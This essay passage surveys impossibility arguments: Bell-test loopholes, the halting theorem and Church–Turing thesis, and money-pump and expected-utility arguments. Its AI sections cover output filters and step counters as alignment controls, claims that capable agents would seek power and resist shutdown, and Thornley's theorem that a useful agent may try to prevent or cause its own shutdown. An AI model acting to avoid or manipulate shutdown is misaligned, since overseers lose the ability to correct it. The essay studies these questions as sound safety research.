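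The two sides disagree about what von Neumann meant and which premise is at fault, but both accept the derivation and agree that Bohm's theory is consistent. Either way, the proof excludes only one class of hidden-variable theories, which narrows the argument.

### Bell's inequality

In Bohm's theory, the motion of one particle can depend on the setting of a magnet near another particle, however far apart the two are. Bell asked in a paper whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature, and proposed replacing the arbitrary premises of the old proofs with a condition of locality, meaning that distant systems do not influence each other. He had answered the question by the time the paper was published.

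The usual form of his result today is the CHSH inequality, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969. A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Each chooses between two settings, 0 and 1, and gets +1 or −1. Suppose that hidden variables fix what Alice would get with each setting, A₀ or A₁, and likewise B₀ or B₁ for Bob. By locality, Alice's result doesn't depend on Bob's setting, and his doesn't depend on hers. Consider the quantity

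A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

B₀ and B₁ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair of particles, and its average cannot exceed 2.

Nobody can measure all four products on one pair, so the experimenters estimate the average of each product from the pairs measured at the corresponding settings, and combine the four averages into a number called *S*. This works only if the settings are independent of the hidden variables, so that each combination of settings samples the same mixture of pairs. If they are, every local hidden-variable theory predicts that *S* is at most 2.

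Quantum mechanics allows a larger *S* for particles in an entangled state, a joint state that can't be described by giving each particle its own state. In one such state, the average product of two spin results is minus the cosine of the angle between the directions measured. Suppose Alice's two directions are perpendicular, and Bob's are at 135° to Alice's in three of the combinations and at 45° in the combination with the minus sign. The first three averages are then 1/√2 and the last is −1/√2, so *S* = 4/√2 = 2√2, or about 2.83. This is the most quantum mechanics allows for any state and any settings.

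Unlike von Neumann's proof, this argument doesn't assume any relation between results and operators. It also makes the question testable, because a measured value above 2 counts against local hidden variables whether or not quantum mechanics is the final theory.

### Loopholes in the tests

Physicists began testing such inequalities in the 1970s and found violations, but every experiment needed extra assumptions. Three loopholes mattered most.

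The locality loophole is open if a signal at the speed of light has time to carry Alice's setting to Bob's detector, because his result may then depend on it. To close the loophole, experimenters must place the stations far apart, choose the settings late and finish the measurements quickly.

**Detection.** Many particles go undetected, and the detected ones may not be typical. Suppose that in half the pairs, both particles give +1 on every setting, except that Alice's escapes detection on setting 1. In the other half, Alice's particle gives +1 on setting 1 but escapes detection on setting 0, and Bob's gives +1 on setting 0 and −1 on setting 1. Neither particle's behavior depends on the distant setting, but if the experimenters discard incomplete pairs, they find *S* = 4, more than even quantum mechanics allows.

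**Freedom of settings.** Something in the past may have influenced both the hidden variables and the choice of measurement settings, so that different settings sample different mixtures of particle pairs.

For years, experimenters could close the locality loophole or the detection loophole, but not both in the same experiment. Photons travel far but often get lost, while the ions that detectors could read reliably sat too close together. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), a team at Delft in the Netherlands, closed both in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*. They used single electron spins in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart. Each spin emitted a photon towards a third laboratory between them, where a particular pattern of detections signalled that the two spins had become entangled. If a photon was lost, no trial took place, and in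 every trial both sides recorded a result, which closed the detection loophole. The team chose the settings and read the spins in slightly less than the 4.27 microseconds light needs to travel between the diamonds, which closed the locality loophole.

The entangling step succeeded about six times in every billion attempts, so 220 hours of measurement yielded only 245 trials. These trials gave *S* = 2.42 ± 0.20. Under local hidden variables, the probability of a violation at least this large was at most 0.039, even if the apparatus could adjust its behaviour based on earlier trials. This result alone is fairly weak evidence against local hidden variables. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports that the team soon repeated the test.

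Two photon experiments supplied much stronger evidence within months. Both used a related inequality that counts a missing photon as a result, so the experimenters didn't have to discard anything, but they did have to detect more than two-thirds of the photons. For *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*, Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues (2015) placed their stations 58 metres apart under the Hofburg palace in Vienna and achieved detection efficiencies of about 79% and 76%. They calculated that the probability of their results under local hidden variables was at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹. They remark that ordinary experimental error is a greater worry than chance when the probability is that small.

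*A strong loophole-free test of local realism* (Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that had a smaller margin in detection efficiency. Stray light raised the required efficiency to 72.5%, and the experiment reached about 75%. Its smallest p-value was 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, which rose to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ after allowing for slightly predictable settings. A Munich group followed in 2017 with a test on entangled atoms 398 metres apart. The agreement between electrons, photons and atoms matters because a technical fault in one kind of apparatus is unlikely to recur in the others.

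### What remains open

Experimenters can restrict the freedom-of-settings loophole but cannot close it. Shalm and colleagues combined two physical sources of random numbers with digits of π and data from films and television programmes, including *Back to the Future*. Anything that influenced their settings would have had to account for all of these sources. In the Big Bell Test of 2016, about 100,000 volunteers chose the settings for 13 experiments, as *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) recounts. Other teams have taken their settings from starlight. *The future of secure communications* (2025) describes an experiment that addressed all three loopholes and in which any common influence must have acted at least 11 years earlier. *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (2026) reports one that used light emitted more than 7 billion years ago by quasars, which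 are very bright, distant galactic centres.

None of this can exclude superdeterminism, the view that hidden variables and measurement settings are correlated because earlier conditions determine both. Superdeterminism would keep physics local and deterministic. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) distinguishes it from retrocausal theories, which also deny that settings and hidden variables are independent, but do so by letting later settings influence earlier hidden variables. Critics often say that superdeterminism abolishes free will, an inference that *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) notes is open to dispute. The inequality requires only that the settings be independent of the hidden variables, and a random number generator with no free will could choose such settings.

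The more serious problem with superdeterminism concerns experimental reasoning in general. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to treatment or placebo at random and assume that the assignment is independent of the patients' health. If such independence can fail for no detectable reason, anyone can explain away the result of any trial. A superdeterminist may answer that it fails only in quantum experiments, but must then explain why film data, human choices and ancient starlight all correlate with the particles in exactly the way needed to produce the quantum predictions, while coin tosses in a hospital remain independent of the patients' health.

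Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) examines whether superdeterministic theories involve a conspiracy, and cites some writers who think denying independence is incoherent and others who have developed theories that deny it. Waegell (2026) argues in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality* for a statistical notion of freedom, in which settings count as free when the individual samples are representative of the observed distributions.

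Physicists are still finding smaller loopholes. An experiment can satisfy the locality condition only if each result is final by the time the electronics record it. If results became definite later, signals might have time to pass between the stations. *Test of the essential collapse-locality loophole* (2026) addresses this possibility. *A Preparation Nonstationarity Loophole in Superconducting-Qubit Bell Tests* (2026) concerns experiments with small superconducting circuits, in which the preparation of the pairs may change over time.

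The case against local hidden variables is therefore nearly closed. The list of objections is probably close to complete, because the proof is short enough to match each known loophole to the step whose assumption it denies. The only premise that no experiment can establish is that the measurement settings are independent of the hidden variables. Hidden variables in general have not been ruled out, because Bohm's theory is nonlocal and Bell's theorem does not apply to it.

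### An escape that nobody was looking for

A proof with longer and more technical premises is harder to check in this way. Coleman and Mandula's theorem is an example. Its stated conditions included that only finitely many types of particle lie below any given mass, and that particles scatter off each other at almost every energy. Dardashti reports that physicists knew of problems with some of the stated conditions. Supersymmetry instead escaped the theorem through an unstated assumption, that the symmetries form an ordinary Lie algebra.

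Three groups found supersymmetry. Golfand and Likhtman, in Moscow, were trying to account for the difference between left and right in the weak nuclear force. Volkov and Akulov, in Kharkov, hoped to explain the neutrino, which physicists then thought had no mass. Wess and Zumino were extending a two-dimensional model from string theory to four dimensions. They noted only in a later paper, in a footnote, that their model seemed to violate the theorem, apparently because its algebra was not an ordinary Lie algebra.

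## From 1936: problems no machine can solve

The theory of computation has a closed impossibility argument, whereas the case against local hidden variables is only nearly closed. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), the English mathematician Alan Turing proved that machines of a certain simple kind cannot solve some precisely stated problems. He also argued that no other step-by-step method can solve them. This second claim is a bridge claim, and most of the later debate has been about it.

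### The halting theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that searches number by number for an exception to a conjecture stops only if there is one. A general test for whether a program stops would therefore settle every conjecture that can be checked this way.

Suppose someone had written such a test, a program H that takes any program and any input and correctly answers whether the program halts on that input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that H cannot exist. It uses H to build a new program, *q*:

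1. *q* takes the text of a program *p* as its input.
2. *q* runs H to find out whether *p* would halt if given its own text.
3. If the answer is yes, *q* goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, *q* stops at once.

Running *q* on its own text leads to a contradiction. If *q* halts, H outputs yes, so *q* loops forever. If *q* does not halt, H outputs no, so *q* halts. H therefore cannot exist. Computer scientists call the halting problem undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case.

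The proof requires only that programs can take programs as input, run other programs as parts, and do the opposite of what a part predicts, so it works for almost any notion of computation. A more powerful kind of machine might decide halting for ordinary programs, but by the same proof it could not decide halting for machines of its own kind.

Turing's paper never mentions halting, though textbooks often credit this proof to him. His machines were supposed to print the digits of a number for ever, and he asked whether a given machine prints infinitely many. He imagined a machine that tests every machine's description in turn and copies one digit from each machine that passes. Eventually it reaches its own description. If it passes itself, it must then copy the digit it is about to write, so it gets stuck. Turing knew a shorter proof but thought it might leave readers feeling that "there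 must be something wrong". According to Hamkins and Nenu, Stephen Kleene published the halting version in 1952 and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

### From machines to methods

A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It reads one square at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table determines what the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next.

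The theorem covers only these machines, but Turing wanted to settle a broader question. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a procedure that would decide, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula of logic is valid. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing needed to know that his machines could carry out every procedure Hilbert might have accepted.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, fills this gap. It holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective calculation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), "effective" is a technical term for a method that someone can follow mechanically from a finite set of exact instructions. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the mathematical version,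 a person works systematically with pencil and paper and has unlimited but finite supplies and time. In the physical version, the person may also use any device that the laws of physics allow.

Church had put his own version forward as a definition of "effectively calculable". Emil Post, who devised almost the same machine as Turing, objected that a definition would hide a discovery about human limits. As Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, recount, he feared it would blind people to "the need of its continual verification". Turing gave an argument instead. He began with a human calculator working on squared paper, and assumed the following:

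- The calculator uses finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ too little to tell apart.
- The calculator can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- Only finitely many states of mind matter, because with infinitely many, some would again be too similar to distinguish. Written notes can replace a complicated state of mind.
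- Each simple step is local. It changes at most one symbol, and the calculator's attention moves only a limited distance.

Turing then defined a machine with one internal state for each state of mind and one rule for each step. For readers who distrusted talk of minds, he described a person who does one step of the calculation at each sitting, leaves a note on how to continue, and forgets everything else, so that the note replaces the state of mind. He admitted that any argument for the thesis must ultimately appeal to intuition.

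### Attempts to deny the premises

The logician Kurt Gödel had endorsed Turing's analysis but later attacked its premise about states of mind. He argued that a mind keeps developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit. Kleene replied that mathematicians must be able to describe an algorithm to one another completely before they use it. They couldn't do that in a finite conversation if later steps depended on states of mind that had not yet developed.

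László Kalmár, a Hungarian logician, denied in the late 1950s that a calculation must use the same method for every input. Turing had already allowed for this when he remarked that people might be able to find any given number of digits of an uncomputable sequence, "but not by a uniform process", because they would need essentially new ideas from time to time. Hilbert wanted one procedure that would settle every case, so Kalmár's proposal gives up that goal.

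The physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can do more than machines. Suppose a program contained everything that people soundly know about which programs never halt. Penrose used the program's own text to construct a case that it cannot settle but that people can, and he concluded that no program could contain all this knowledge. Boker and Dershowitz report two main replies. The first is that people make mistakes, so a program that matched them would too, but Penrose's construction needs a program that makes none. The second is that the program might be entirely correct but too long for anyone to see that it is, and then people could not settle the case either.

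Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues appealed to the busy beaver function, which gives the largest number of marks that a halting Turing machine with *n* states can leave on a blank tape. No Turing machine computes it for every *n*. They argued that if people are clever enough to find one value, they will eventually find the next. One critic compared this argument to predicting that the record for the 100 metres will fall to zero because runners keep breaking it.

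### Better reasons for the thesis

By the late 1930s, logicians had several independent definitions of effective calculation. Church had two, one based on a notation for functions called the lambda calculus and one on equations that define a function step by step. All of them covered the same functions as Turing's machines, and so has every general-purpose programming language since.

Dershowitz and Gurevich consider this weak evidence, and quote the logician Georg Kreisel's question: "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" The Bell tests agreed across electrons, photons and atoms, and experiments that different are unlikely to share a technical fault. People who write definitions with the same idea in mind can more easily share an oversight. Some logicians had already made such a mistake in the 1920s, when they thought that a class called the primitive recursive functions contained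 everything calculable. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann found a function outside the class that anyone could calculate by following rules.

Turing's argument also left a gap for machines, which can change many things at once, unlike a person with a pencil. *Physical computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2007) describes how his former student Robin Gandy addressed this in 1980 by proving that any machine satisfying four idealised physical principles is equivalent to some Turing machine. The principles follow from assuming that a machine's parts cannot be arbitrarily small and that signals cannot travel arbitrarily fast. The next state of each region then depends only on a limited neighbourhood, however many regions work in parallel. Gandy initially stated his thesis for anything a machine can calculate, but *Physical computation* notes that he immediately restricted it to discrete, deterministic mechanical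 devices.

Dershowitz and Gurevich returned to the original question, about effective methods, and derived the thesis from four postulates:

- An algorithm goes through a sequence of separate states, and each state determines the next.
- A state may be any mathematical structure, meaning a collection of objects with operations on them. Replacing the objects with others makes no difference if the structure stays the same.
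- Each step depends on a fixed, finite list of expressions, so no single step can examine an unlimited number of items.
- At the start, the algorithm has only its input and basic operations such as addition and comparison.

The first three postulates imply that a finite list of commands, each of the form "if this holds, change that value", can imitate the algorithm step by step. The fourth implies that these commands need only ordinary arithmetic, so a programmer can write them in an ordinary programming language and a Turing machine can run them. Without the fourth postulate, an algorithm could start with a table of answers to the halting problem.

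Critics reply that this only shifts the dispute to whether the postulates cover every effective method. People can dispute that, but anyone who believes in an effective method beyond Turing machines must now say which postulate it violates. The second postulate also guards against the kind of failure that undid Coleman and Mandula's theorem, whose proof allowed only one kind of algebra. Turing's states were strings of symbols and Gandy's were nested sets, but Dershowitz and Gurevich allow any structure that mathematicians use to describe a fixed situation.

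The argument is therefore closed for effective calculation. Gödel's and Kalmár's denials require giving up the goal of a single method fixed in advance, while Penrose's and Bringsjord's do not establish that people have such a method. The postulates are a positive reason to think the list of denials is complete, although accepting the postulates still takes judgement. A single function like Ackermann's would refute the thesis if people could calculate it by rule and no Turing machine could, but nobody has produced one in ninety years.

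### Physical devices

The physical version has much less support. One proposed exception is an accelerating machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps within two seconds, and its owner could then check whether its program had halted. Some physicists have argued that general relativity permits something similar near certain black holes. A computer on Earth would run for ever, while a traveller entering the black hole would receive its result after a finite time on her own clock. Critics doubt that the required conditions are physically realistic, and point out that she could never send the result back to Earth.

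A physical constant might also have digits that no Turing machine can compute. A device that measured it to any desired precision could do something no Turing machine can, but nobody knows of such a constant or of a way to measure one so precisely. True randomness is a weaker objection. A device that prints random digits produces something no ordinary Turing machine can, but it does not calculate a function, because it gives different outputs for the same input. On the dominant view, quantum computers can be faster than Turing machines but cannot compute any additional functions.

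A working device of this kind would refute the physical version but not the mathematical one, because nobody can imitate a black hole with pencil and paper. The halting theorem would still hold for Turing machines.

### "Not for all" and "not for any"

People usually overstate the result by forgetting that it only rules out a method that works for all programs. Rice's theorem extends it from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. For example, if a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints "bad", it could also solve the halting problem. For any program *p* and input, we could write a new program that runs *p* on that input with its output hidden, and then prints "bad". The new program prints "bad" exactly when *p* halts, so the checker would tell us whether *p* halts.

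People can still check particular programs. A program that prints "hello" and stops plainly halts. Turing noted in 1936 that although no general process identifies the machines that print for ever, we can often show that whole classes of machines do. *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, similarly says that people can often choose machines that do halt, and adds that they can restrict themselves to computations shorter than a quadrillion steps.

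Designers can therefore write programs in a form that makes them easy to check. Inspectors who receive programs from others can also reject every program that arrives without a proof of safety. They will turn away some safe programs, but the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program.

Hamkins and Nenu explain that the halting problem can be undecidable across all inputs even for one fixed machine, if that machine can run any program it receives. Any fixed set of axioms also leaves unsettled whether some individual programs halt, a limit related to Löb's theorem. The halting theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and a program running on one must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state. But a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far too many to search.

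*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) takes the halting theorem to show that computers are "inherently incapable" of predicting what their algorithms will do before running them. Computers can predict this for many algorithms, but not for all. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. But even when a question about a system's behaviour over all possible inputs is undecidable, it may still be possible to predict reliably how the system will behave on the inputs it actually receives.

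### AI systems that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this mistake. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Melo and colleagues assume a judge, a program that correctly decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They call a system aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether a system is aligned for every possible AI system. Some recent arguments that alignment is impossible also use this result. Melo and colleagues conclude instead that designers should build systems from parts already proved aligned, using operations that preserve alignment, and should ensure that the systems always halt.

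Their main example is a neural network that performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations on an input of *L* bits. It always halts, so an inspector could in principle run it on all 2^*L* inputs and judge every output. They acknowledge that this is impractical. A text of 125 characters, at eight bits each, allows about 10^301 inputs. They therefore prefer a filter that judges each output as it appears and replaces any rejected output with a safe default. For an AI agent, which runs a model in a loop, they suggest a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps.

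Melo and colleagues overstate their case, however, when they write that making halting decidable also makes alignment decidable. For any program M, we can write a second program that takes a number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, and prints "bad" if M has stopped by then and "good" otherwise. The second program halts on every input. But it prints "bad" for some *n* exactly when M halts, so no general method can tell whether such programs ever print "bad". Exhaustive checking works for the neural network because the network always halts and has finitely many possible inputs.

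People can prove things about a system's safety even if the system never halts. For example, the code of a program that prints "good" forever is enough to prove that it never prints "bad".

This objection does not defeat the filter, because the filter judges only the outputs the system actually produces. It needs a model and a judge that always halt, and a default output that is acceptable for every input. Given these, the combined system meets the definition of alignment however bad the model inside it is. The remaining difficulty is writing a judge that recognises every harmful output, including actions that do harm only in combination with later ones. Melo and colleagues assume such a judge and call defining it the main practical difficulty.

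## From 1944: the claim that rational agents must maximise expected utility

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In 1944 von Neumann, whose proof about hidden variables had appeared twelve years earlier, and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Writers on AI risk later built on their work to argue that it is impossible for a capable agent to avoid exploitation without acting as an expected-utility maximiser. The underlying theorem is correct, but it is not about exploitation, and one of its axioms is probably as optional as flatness was for the matches.

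### The theorem and its four axioms

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms about an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
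- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when it ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function *u*. In the notation of Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

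Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where the sums run over all outcomes ω. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

To see how the axioms produce numbers, suppose an agent's best possible outcome is a holiday, its worst is getting nothing, and a book is somewhere between. We give the holiday a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. We then find the gamble between the holiday and nothing that the agent likes exactly as much as the book. If that gamble has a 30% chance of the holiday, the book has a utility of 0.3. By independence, we can replace the book in any lottery with a 30% chance of the holiday, so a coin toss for the book is worth a 15% chance of the holiday. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the holiday, and the agent prefers a larger chance.

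The construction depends on completeness as well as continuity. An agent without complete preferences might not rank the gamble against the book at probabilities between 20% and 40%, so no single number would describe how much it values the book. The theorem does not imply that such an agent would be worse off for having incomplete preferences.

### From money pumps to AI risk

Money-pump arguments are meant to supply the missing penalty. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) introduces them with a newly hired academic who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Because of the rank, she prefers A to contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and B to contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and takes a $20 bribe each time. She ends up with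 her original contract and $60 less.

If she knew about all three offers in advance, she would accept only the first. Gustafsson therefore rearranges them. The dean first offers to let her keep A for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers B, and if she refuses again, he offers C. She knows that she would take C at the last offer, so refusing B would get her C. She prefers B to C, so she would take B at the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore get her B, and she would rather pay the fee and keep A. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

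The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in 2007, in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. He set out to derive expected-utility maximisation from the absence of such vulnerabilities instead of assuming axioms. Later writers used a general version of his argument. It starts from the idea of a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none:

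1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximisers.

Many of these writers added that such systems would probably seek power and resources and resist shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal. The argument is still in use. Levine suggests that competition may select for agents that seem to maximise an objective, because agents with intransitive preferences will pay to trade around a cycle.

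In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem supports the first premise. He reviewed the theorems cited for it. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that are sure to lose money, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start. In Thornley's view, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook preferences without cycles for a full ranking.

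One critic thought that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too strictly, and gave a short proof that if nobody can money-pump an agent, its preferences are not cyclic. The proof describes the agent by a function that gives the price it would pay to exchange any possible world for any other. As the critic acknowledged, this function assumes completeness because it gives a price for every pair. Coleman and Mandula's theorem was similarly restricted to ordinary Lie algebras by the way it described symmetries.

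### A pump that permits but does not force

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. Someone who doesn't mind which of two ten-dollar pots she gets will prefer whichever one we add a dollar to. If the agent has a preferential gap, it may still have no preference after a small improvement. For example, someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar comes with the egg. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. People can choose arbitrarily across a gap, so the fact that everyone has to choose something does not establish completeness.

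Let A be the egg, A⁻ the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has a gap between A and B and another between B and A⁻. It starts with A, and a trader makes two offers:

1. The agent may swap A for B.
2. If it did so, it may swap B for A⁻.

The agent may trade A for B because it does not prefer A to B, and then trade B for A⁻ because it does not prefer B to A⁻. It would then have A⁻ when it could have kept A, which is a dominated result. But its preferences permit these trades without requiring them, whereas the professor's preferences required her to pay. The trader also takes a risk, because the agent may stop at B.

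Thornley proposed blocking the pump with a rule that an agent never chooses an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A⁻ and keep B. This doesn't go against any strict preference, because the agent has none between B and A⁻.

The rule works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last of them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces only B and C. Because it planned ahead, at least one of these is not worse than A. The rule could force the agent to act against a strict preference only if B were worse than A and C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so both remaining options would be worse than A, which planning ahead has ruled out.

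Some critics replied that an agent with this rule and a good memory would look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. Thornley, who comments on the forum LessWrong as EJT, answered with a counterexample. An agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B plus a dollar. His rule allows all three choices. An agent with complete preferences that willingly made the first two swaps would have to be indifferent between A and B, so it would accept the third.

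### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump does not force the agent to lose. He designed another in which an agent with gaps pays at the first step, provided that it takes precautions. An agent takes precautions, in his sense, if it never continues when continuing might leave it worse off and cannot leave it better off. The agent again starts with A, and the gaps are wide enough to survive small losses:

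1. Take A⁻, or continue.
2. Take A⁻⁻, which is slightly worse than A⁻, or continue.
3. Take B, or continue.
4. Take B⁻, which is slightly worse than B, or keep A.

At step 4 the agent might choose either option. At step 3, continuing might therefore lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so the agent takes B. Step 2 is then a choice between A⁻⁻ and B, and the agent might choose either. At step 1, continuing might lead to A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A⁻. So the agent takes A⁻, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

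Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. After refusing A⁻ the agent will not take A⁻⁻, and after refusing B it will not take B⁻. So if it continues at step 1, it will end up with A or B. A is better than A⁻ and B is no worse than A⁻, so the agent has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson excludes such rules with decision-tree separability, one of ten assumptions he lists for his argument. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Once A is gone, having turned it down is a sunk cost and should not count. He argues that agents who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan have problems of their own. EJT replies that these problems are milder for agents with gaps than for agents with cyclic preferences. To stick to a plan, an agent with cyclic preferences must at some point take an option it likes less than another it could have,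 while an agent with gaps uses its past plan only to choose between options when it prefers neither.

The principle matters less for predictions about AI than for Gustafsson's own question of what rationality requires. He holds that it is irrelevant whether an agent will ever meet a money pump. Someone making predictions about AI needs a reason to expect that systems that violate separability will lose out or change, and an agent that follows Thornley's rule loses nothing in these pumps. Without completeness, the other axioms are also in doubt, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume it. For continuity, he says he has only something close to a money-pump argument.

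### Whether the gaps would last

Other critics asked which agents are likely to exist. One pointed out that an agent has to remember what it turned down, and might put that memory to better use. Another thought that an agent with one gap would differ only slightly from a utility maximiser. Thornley agreed, but noted that an agent can have many gaps. He also granted that people who built the most powerful agent they could, with little understanding of it, might well produce something close to a utility maximiser. He was arguing against the claim that money pumps would later turn an agent with gaps into a utility maximiser.

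John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a different way for gaps to close, also in 2023. They treated an agent with gaps as a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose there are two members, and one of two equally likely offers will arrive. One offer would raise the first member's utility by 10 and lower the second's by 1, and the other would do the reverse. If the members keep their vetoes, the one who would lose will veto whichever offer arrives. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each gains 4.5 on average. The committee then behaves as if it were maximising the sum of its members' utilities.

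This is a more serious challenge than a money pump because the gaps leave the agent worse off even when nobody is trying to exploit it. But it shows only that an agent will close gaps that prevent such bargains. Work by Sami Petersen from the same year supports Thornley on this point. Petersen formally stated a rule like Thornley's, proved that agents who follow it avoid dominated plans, and argued that following it need not close all their gaps.

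### Utility over whole histories

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had separately objected in 2018 that even if every capable agent maximises some utility function, this may predict very little about what the agent does. If the outcomes are complete histories of what the agent observes and does, then for any way of behaving, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent always behaves that way and 0 to every other history. An agent that behaves that way is then maximising expected utility. Shah's examples included a robot that only twitches.

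To predict that an agent will gather resources or resist shutdown, we have to assume that it cares about something narrower, such as the state of the world after it has acted. That may often be true, since developers train many systems to achieve results. But this assumption about goals does not follow from the axioms.

Money-pump arguments need a similar premise, because a professor who enjoys bribing deans has lost nothing by paying $60. Gustafsson acknowledges that any sequence of choices could count as rational without some limit on how finely we distinguish outcomes. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This standard may work for people, but a designer can build a machine that cares about any difference at all.

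The original argument therefore fails, but a narrower one holds. An agent with cyclic preferences over outcomes it values only for themselves can be exploited, unless it sticks to plans that go against those preferences. The claim that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences over outcomes is a prediction about training and competition, and no theorem establishes it.

### Thornley's shutdown theorem

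Thornley then used similar axioms to prove a new impossibility result about the shutdown problem. In his version, the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem's six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
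- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It does not mind when probability shifts between options that it is indifferent between.
- It predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

Suppose the agent can prevent the button from being pressed, leave it alone, or press it, and that each option makes a press more likely than the one before. Let U be what the agent expects if nobody presses the button and P what it expects if somebody does. The agent then faces a lottery that yields P with probability *q*, the probability of a press, and U otherwise. An agent that prefers U to P wants *q* as small as possible, so it prevents the press, while an agent that prefers P to U presses the button.

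An agent with no preference between U and P would be safe. But Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, summarise a further theorem as showing that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one or the other. EJT gives the core of the reasoning. A useful agent must prefer some plan A⁺ to a slightly worse plan A. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A, then by transitivity it prefers A⁺ to shutdown. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A⁺, it prefers shutdown to A. So it cannot be indifferent between shutdown and both plans.

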